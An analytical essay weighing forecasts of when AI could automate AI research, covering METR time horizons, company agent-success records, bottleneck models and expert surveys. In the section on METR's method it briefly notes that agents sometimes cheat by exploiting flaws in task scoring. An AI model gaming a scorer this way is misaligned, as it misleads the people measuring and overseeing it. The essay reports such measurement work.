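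The 52-fold training speedup looks the most dramatic, because a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The test used a tiny model that runs on ordinary processors, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. Clark also doesn't say how far a skilled engineer would get in a month.

PostTrainBench seems the best guide to real research, since it most resembles the job of researchers at AI companies and compares AI with a hard human standard. The human score comes from small models that skilled researchers at those companies finished for release. In the spring, AI started from the unfinished versions of the same models and improved them roughly half as much as the researchers had.

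Clark adds that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours. Much of a researcher's day is spent on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and these now fall within that range.

He accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend. That works if the flaws differ from test to test and roughly cancel out. But in all four tests, someone other than the AI has chosen the problem and how to score the answer, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't correct for that.

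### From the parts to the whole

Even if AI could do every part of the job, it might not be able to do the whole job alone. Suppose a project has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Clark doesn't apply this kind of arithmetic to his forecast, though he uses it to warn that an AI safety method that is 99.9% accurate would be only about 95% accurate after 50 generations of self-improvement.

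The calculation is too pessimistic if an AI notices and fixes its own mistakes. Current models must do this to some extent, or they could hardly finish tasks that take a person 12 hours. But in those tasks, a failed test or a crashed program often reveals the mistake. A badly chosen comparison in an experiment produces no error message, so the AI may build several more experiments on the result.

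Pachocki made a related point in an April interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that even when a year-long project has a clear measure of success, deciding what to do on the first day is "a pretty open-ended problem". So to run a long project, AI needs good judgement as well as the ability to keep working, and short tests can't show whether its judgement is good enough.

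AI has since become much better at completing whole tasks, as Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic suggests. But the gains are uneven at OpenAI, which reported in November that agents succeed alone at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 35% of jobs launching them. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

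This is progress towards Clark's event, but Anthropic said in September that Claude was not yet working fully autonomously, and OpenAI said in November that people were still central to AI development. The small-model demonstration that Clark expected would test whether AI can join the stages, using relatively little computing power. It would be weaker evidence about frontier models, where one bad decision can waste an enormous amount of computing power.

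### From engineering to original ideas

Clark thought in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he argued that it might not need to. In his account, researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, fix what breaks and repeat. He calls this "meat and potatoes" engineering. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. An uncreative AI could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

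Pachocki gives a similar history of the field, in which new algorithms are largely discoveries that researchers make on the way to larger systems, and progress on algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. This supports Clark's claim that brilliant ideas are not the main constraint. But it also weakens the case for a sudden speed-up, because if progress depends mostly on computing power, replacing engineers with AI removes a less important limit.

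Clark put 2027 at only 30% because he thought AI still lacked originality. The evidence for it in the spring was thin. A team of mathematicians had used a Gemini model on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting. Clark also noted that ten years after AlphaGo's game, people still used a move by the Go program as their standard example of machine creativity.

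In October he moved his forecast to 2027, partly because a series of mathematical results looked creative to him, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). These results resolve much of his earlier doubt about whether AI can be original, although he had warned in May that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

His other reason was TasteVal, the test of experimental judgement. Each AI model received ready-made problems from AI development, such as choosing training data, and proposed experiments. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments and returned the results for the model to interpret. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that the researchers compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human standard with less than half the computing power for experiments,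 and NDTV puts its cost per attempt at about a thirtieth of the experts'.

That is a strong result for a skill that forecasters had treated as especially human. But the models didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving or train a new AI system. The researchers also chose tasks with quick results that were easy to check, and the experts may not have been the most experienced people in the field. TasteVal shows that AI can use few experiments on a problem that someone gives it, but Clark had been waiting for unorthodox ideas.

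For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the OpenAI researchers responsible for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

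People don't always remember accurately who thought of what in a long conversation. The change may also be less abrupt than it looks, since Pachocki had already said in April that an older model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had supplied some minor but useful ideas. Still, AI seems to have started contributing to original research in at least one important area of model development. In both examples from GPT-6.2 Astra, the model worked with a person, which takes much less autonomy than setting a research direction alone.

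### Dates from other laboratory leaders

Anthropic is vaguer about timing than its co-founder. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls full RSI possible but not inevitable, and the timeline gives the year as "20XX?".

In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected RSI to speed up the company's work further over the next 12 months, The Random Archivist reports. Neither remark gives a date for when AI will do research without people.

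Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gives dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October he expected it in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. He had said in December 2025 that it could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). AGI in his sense should be able to do AI research, so his forecast is consistent with full automation of that research by about 2029. Full automation could come earlier, because it wouldn't require AI to match people at everything else. Hassabis is now Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair, and he no longer runs the laboratory day to day after a change announced in August, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

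All these companies benefit when investors believe such systems are close. OpenAI announced its 2028 goal in the same week as a corporate restructuring and plans for about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure. It published the June version on the day it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). The motive can also be political. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

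The same people also know things that outsiders don't, because they see unreleased models and watch their own staff use them. This is a good reason to take Pachocki's expectations seriously, since he says they come from internal results. It adds less to Clark's forecast, which he based mainly on public information, so outsiders can check his argument without having to trust Anthropic.

The opportunities companies give up are better evidence of their sincerity than the dates they announce. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has chosen not to prioritise this, because automating AI research and alignment is more urgent. Chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a statement, which Clark reprinted, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated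 AI research. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they thought the technology was decades away, though they could be sincere and still be wrong by several years.

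## The case that it will take much longer

Most people who expect a longer wait accept that AI already does much of the work inside AI companies, but doubt that this will soon lead to research without people. Some argue that the tasks AI can't do will delay the rest, and others that organisations need decades to adapt to a new technology. Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have been measuring AI on tasks much tidier than real research.

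### Bottlenecks

Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part and *p*/*s* for the faster part. The total speed-up is therefore:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of the job (*p* = 0.8) 20 times faster (*s* = 20), the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 of the original time, a speed-up of about 4.2 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 5, because the other fifth of the job would take as long as before.

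The usual reply is that *p* will rise as AI learns to do more of the job.

| Share of the job AI speeds up (*p*) | Total speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Total speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, so the dispute is about those. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project models the automated share of coding tasks as an S-shaped curve whose upper limit is above 100%, so the curve reaches 100% on a definite date. A curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave people some important coding tasks, which the team considers unrealistic. This assumption seems reasonable for coding, but anyone who thinks some tasks will remain very hard to automate will reject it.

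In AI research, *p* could get quite high before AI has to do much of the thinking. The eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described planning as vital but quick compared with coding and debugging. However, the formula uses shares of elapsed time, and staff hours can be a poor guide to those because researchers also wait for experiments to run.

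The recent speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with the bottleneck argument. A company could get the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project derives from METR's estimate by having AI do about 43% of the work 20 times faster, even if the rest went no faster.

Bottlenecks might also delay automation by only a few years. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes a simple model with deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at the rates of early 2026, the model's median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. By 2035, most of its simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. Late 2032 is much later than 2027, but a forecast in the 2050s would require a stronger bottleneck than Kwa's.

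Progress may be delayed because research is difficult to do in parallel. A company with a million AI researchers can't use them all at once if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how quickly technology for running research in parallel might improve. If this technology improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs grow, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

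Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by estimating the strength of the feedback loop, which he thinks would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point. Both arguments are mainly about what happens after AI takes over research, so they are little reason to think the takeover itself is decades away.

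### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good test of the bottleneck argument because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

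| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to review the code and decide whether the product is ready. The researchers also found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

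Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows. This number describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. Take a single stage in which AI output *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally (the equal weights are just for illustration). The stage then produces:

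((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If *A* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, production rises to only about 1.26. This limit is lower than the 2 that the earlier formula gave for a job split in half, because here people can't use the time they save on coding to do more reviewing.

Research follows a similar sequence, from code to experiments to a finding that people believe. If people still have to check every finding, AI could greatly increase the number of experiments but increase the number of reliable results much less.

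But the study doesn't cover internal software, which is much of what AI companies write when they develop models. It also doesn't measure quality directly, and it counts a release with ten new features the same as a release with one. The paper dates from May 2026, and the bottleneck would ease if newer models write code that needs less review. Its 30% figure is therefore better evidence that bottlenecks exist than of how long they will last.

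### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world through products and institutions that people had to build. They contrast this with the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

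Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages: companies develop a capability, turn it into products, find early users and finally reorganise work around it. The last stage takes decades. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could power machines anywhere, which allowed a new factory layout based on the assembly line. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects AI's effects to take decades for a similar reason.

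Many economists also separate what AI can do from what it will change. Karger (2026) and his co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year.

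The adoption argument is fairly weak for research inside AI companies, because their staff use new models before anyone else, already run their experiments on computers, and badly want the work automated. The argument is much stronger for medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, as Narayanan points out. It could also apply to publishing, since journals would have to decide what to do with papers that no person takes responsibility for.

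Narayanan thinks companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, and he doesn't say it is decades away, but he thinks the term covers too much. At one extreme, a system tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. A company could announce that it had achieved the first while the second was still far off.

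Narayanan's doubts about automating research itself have more to do with the parts of a job that nobody writes down. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it and delivering something people can rely on. He says writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. By the bottleneck formula, making that third instantaneous would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts may even be growing.

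In September, Narayanan applied this to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. The chart's highest level, which seems to mean that AI does a task entirely by itself, was still at zero. But he predicted that even if AI did 100% of the tasks, people would have to do the "interstitial" work between them, which is essential but hard to specify. For example, someone has to notice that two teams' results don't fit together and decide whether the mismatch is worth a month of work.

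This is a better argument than pointing to tasks that AI can't do yet, because it explains why measured automation might keep rising without ever covering the whole job. Its weakness is that work can be hard to specify without being hard for AI. People already give agents vague requests, and an agent with a standing goal has to find tasks that nobody specified. On TasteVal, for example, AI matched experts at choosing experiments. Narayanan needs to give a reason to expect that AI will stay bad at the rest of the job.

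One possible reason is unreliability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team measured agents' consistency, how well they handle small changes, how well they detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Current reliability may be enough for an assistant, but probably not for a system that runs its own research.

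Narayanan also warns that making researchers more productive doesn't always speed up progress. By most measures, he says, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone asks the same few models for ideas. He suspects it's too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

Some of the delay Narayanan expects is deliberate. He wants people to remain a bottleneck so that they stay in control, and he considers fully closed-loop RSI a sensible target for regulation. If companies or governments ignored that advice, his forecast would depend on the technical obstacles alone.

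### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's time-horizon tasks, like most benchmark tasks, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that this biases forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend to research. In a real project, the request may be ambiguous or impossible, and the tools may break halfway through.

A constant gap between tidy and messy work wouldn't delay autonomous research much. Naam accepts that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the time horizon doubled every four months, AI would close that gap in a little over two years. His case therefore depends on the gap widening, which he infers from figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work.

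AI could plausibly keep improving on the tests while improving much more slowly at the job, which would widen the gap between the two. In his September essay, Naam explains that AI learns fastest where computers can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Formal mathematics and parts of coding fit this description. Messy work is hard to use in benchmarks or training because nobody can mark it automatically.

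The argument assumes that skill at tidy tasks doesn't transfer well to messy ones. Some of it clearly does, since AI companies are handing so much of their research over to AI. Naam's criticism also applies more to forecasts based on time horizons than to those based on uplift, because staff estimate uplift from real, messy projects, though they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Sceptical claims that no longer hold

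Some older reasons for expecting a long wait no longer hold. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models weren't particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that this is "clearly no longer the case", because the models now solve important open problems in mathematics. These problems include Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which Naam cites as an AI success.

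De Neufville has also changed his mind about AI's judgement. He had said AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks it's close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville still considers AI's judgement generally worse than people's, but AI makes up for it with analysis that would take him a week.

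In a keynote given before the autumn's mathematical results, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. This year's proofs make that hard to maintain for mathematics. His more careful claim, that AI is much better at work whose results can be checked, still holds, because few results can be checked as thoroughly as a proof.

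### What expert panels expect

The most distant dates come from panels of experts, who mostly answer questions about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

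The 2050 figure assumes that it happens this century, and experts give a 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

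However, the panel's definition of AGI requires far more than automated research. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work in every mostly non-physical occupation. An AI that had taken over AI research but was a mediocre lawyer wouldn't qualify. Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and AGI in this sense much later, but only if they believed that the researcher AI couldn't quickly learn the other jobs.

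The same panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Experts thought the longest time horizon at that success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Naam later estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at around 11 hours, using the rule that links time horizons to ECI scores. If this indirect estimate is roughly right, AI reached the experts' 2030 milestone this year.

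Earlier surveys by the panel also underestimated the pace of progress. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Experts gave it a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year after the survey.

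At the end of 2025, the panel turned to AI research and development and related trends such as coding ability and hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

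The experts may be better at judging how slowly society changes than how quickly models improve, so these misses don't refute their AGI date. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. The panel's medians should therefore get less weight where they depend on AI's technical progress.

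Other public forecasts also tend to cover more than research. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks predictions of when AI will fully automate most cognitive work. The predictions come from individual researchers and from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts.

Google DeepMind has set two warning thresholds for AI in machine-learning research, one for automating it and one for greatly accelerating it. The company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither as reached. In October, FutureSearch (2026) estimated a chance of about 31% that the company will report crossing at least one of them before the end of 2027. The chance that some company reaches such a threshold by then should be higher, because the forecast covers only Google DeepMind and counts only what it reports.

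## Do benchmark results carry over to real research work?

Published estimates of the length of task AI can do alone range from a few minutes to a working week. The long estimates come from METR's tests, which mostly use self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The short ones come from records of how staff at AI companies use agents in their work. If METR's trend continues and applies to real research, AI will be able to attempt month-long projects within a year, but the company records give much less reason to expect that.

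### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to do each task. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. Because failed attempts are left out, a task that many people fail may look shorter than it really is.

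Next, an AI agent tries each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. They then fit a logistic curve, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

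For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If we take the 16 hours as exact, *b* is about 0.85, so the odds of success fall by a little under half each time task length doubles.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve for Mythos Preview implies a 95% horizon of roughly half an hour, though this extrapolates well beyond the success rates METR reports. So even on METR's tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon may be reliable only on quite short ones.

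### The trend and its limits

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. METR has changed its tasks over the years, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
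| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about elevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

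Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 lost more than half of its horizon, although neither model had changed. The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. With the earlier tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days.

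The more serious problem is that the test is nearly too easy for the models. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview therefore runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated.

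The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. For 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR estimated the length instead of timing anyone. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed so few people and they resembled its own staff. This seems too strong, because if the human times were all off by the same factor, every model's horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. But errors that are worse for long tasks would distort the trend, and METR has the fewest measurements for those tasks.

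### Harder and messier tasks

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and some that a computer can't score.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached task lengths of about a working week, or 40 hours of human work, and that task length doubled about every 3.6 months. This is already past the 24 hours that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave as her median forecast for the end of 2026, which she revisits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The result also fits the older data, since going from GPT-5's 3.5 hours to 40 hours in 13 months takes a doubling about every 3.7 months.

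AI did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much as Naam does, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to training, where companies can't easily reward a model for success that is vague or takes months to confirm.

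Designing a useful test is real AI research, so this is better evidence about autonomous research than another coding score. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", so the result doesn't show that progress on such work has stopped. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them, and most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are still estimates.

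Even in ordinary software work, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set, and that their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to colleagues. METR also lists ways its tasks are easier than real ones. For example, hardly any penalize a single mistake, require the agent to save a scarce resource, or involve other agents.

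### What the company records contain

OpenAI published its first records of this kind in September 2026. It used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. In November OpenAI released an update with a revised method that counts only tasks agents completed on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
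|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a time horizon of a working week should complete most four-hour tasks, but in October the agents failed more than half of the tasks in that range.

The lack of checkable answers in the open-ended parts of research, where METR also found AI weak, can't fully explain why agents do worse at real research than on benchmarks. Benchmark scores are highest in programming, yet TechRadar reports that agents succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks that involved code for running finished models. Code inside a company has to work with a large system that other people built, and much of what a programmer needs to know about that system may not be written down. The coding tasks may also have been longer than the analysis tasks.

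The September analysis left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. These may include much of the messiest work, such as experiments that researchers quietly abandoned, in which case the published success rates are too high. The task lengths were also estimated by a classifier, so for most long tasks, nobody timed the people on either side of the comparison.

OpenAI also measures how long agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that in the November data the figure had climbed from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running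 at least four agents at once. It also relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

Running time is a poor measure of work done. An agent that makes no progress all night adds to the total, as do four agents that try the same thing. But agents are much faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a good agent-workday might replace most of a human week. The figures still show that researchers find agents useful enough to keep several running, even though the agents fail so often.

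### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam used these records to calculate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which had published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. He then used ECI scores to estimate the task length that METR's test would give for the companies' models. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real figures. By his calculation, the figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

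His estimate of the benchmark horizon is indirect, but METR's November result supports it. If Astra's 50% horizon is a working week and its curve is as steep as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon is about eight hours.

A rough check also supports the OpenAI figure. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two October success rates at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints of the two ranges), crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam is luck, since he had more data and adjusted it, but the two methods give similarly short times.

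This check also shows how much the gap depends on the success rate. At 50%, a working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, which is about half the gap Naam reports at 80%. As tasks get longer, success falls more slowly in real use than on benchmarks, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length.

### Ambiguous and impossible requests

Some of those failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests and from broken tools. METR removes such tasks from its test when it finds them, so Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be lower than 16 minutes.

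To see how big the allowance would have to be to close the gap, suppose that 10% of the requests were impossible for any agent. Dividing the October success rates by 0.9 and redrawing the curve gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The horizon would be 44 minutes if 20% were impossible, and about 77 minutes if 30% were.

Impossible requests can't explain the whole gap unless they are more common among longer tasks. Agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. For that to be 80% of the possible ones, at least 56% of the tasks would have to be impossible. But agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so at most 54% of those could have been impossible.

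A good researcher can often resolve an ambiguous task, unlike an impossible one. If a colleague asks "why did last night's run get worse?", part of the job is to find out which run she means and what she is comparing it with. Autonomous research requires this skill, so adjusting an agent's score to excuse these failures overstates its ability. Failures caused by broken tools are more excusable, although human researchers have to work around broken tools too.

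### Newcomers and experts

An expert who works on a project every day may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed, according to an estimate Naam cites. Naam accepts that this explains part of the gap but thinks the gap is too large for this to be the only cause.

The difference in whose time is being measured could still explain most of the gap. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's own researchers would take, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's testers 160 minutes. OpenAI's 33-fold gap would then shrink to 3.3-fold, and Google's 41-fold gap to about fourfold. If AI improved at real work as fast as METR's latest results show it improving on test tasks, it would close the remaining gap in six or seven months.

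However, tenfold is the top of the estimated range, and it isn't clear whose speed the classifier's estimates refer to. The correction is right when asking whether METR's test is accurate, because METR never claimed that the test measures experts' time. But a company that wants to replace its researchers needs AI to do what they do in a day, with all they know about the project, so for that purpose the 16 minutes is the relevant number.

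### Whether real work is improving more slowly

Naam's argument depends on the gap growing, because AI improving at METR's pace would close even a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half. Faisal reports that Naam finds the gap has roughly tripled since June.

The answer again depends on the success rate. The table uses the same rough curves as before, one through OpenAI's two success rates for March and one through those for October.

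| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

AI performance on real work has improved almost as fast as on METR's benchmark at a 50% success rate, but has barely improved at 80%. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie far below the task lengths those points cover, so the 19-month figure is very uncertain. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data, also found slow growth at 80%.

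Something similar may have happened on METR's test. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 had seemed to jump ahead of the earlier trend on its 50% horizon but was close to it at 80%. They suggested noise in the 50% estimates as one possible explanation. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar.

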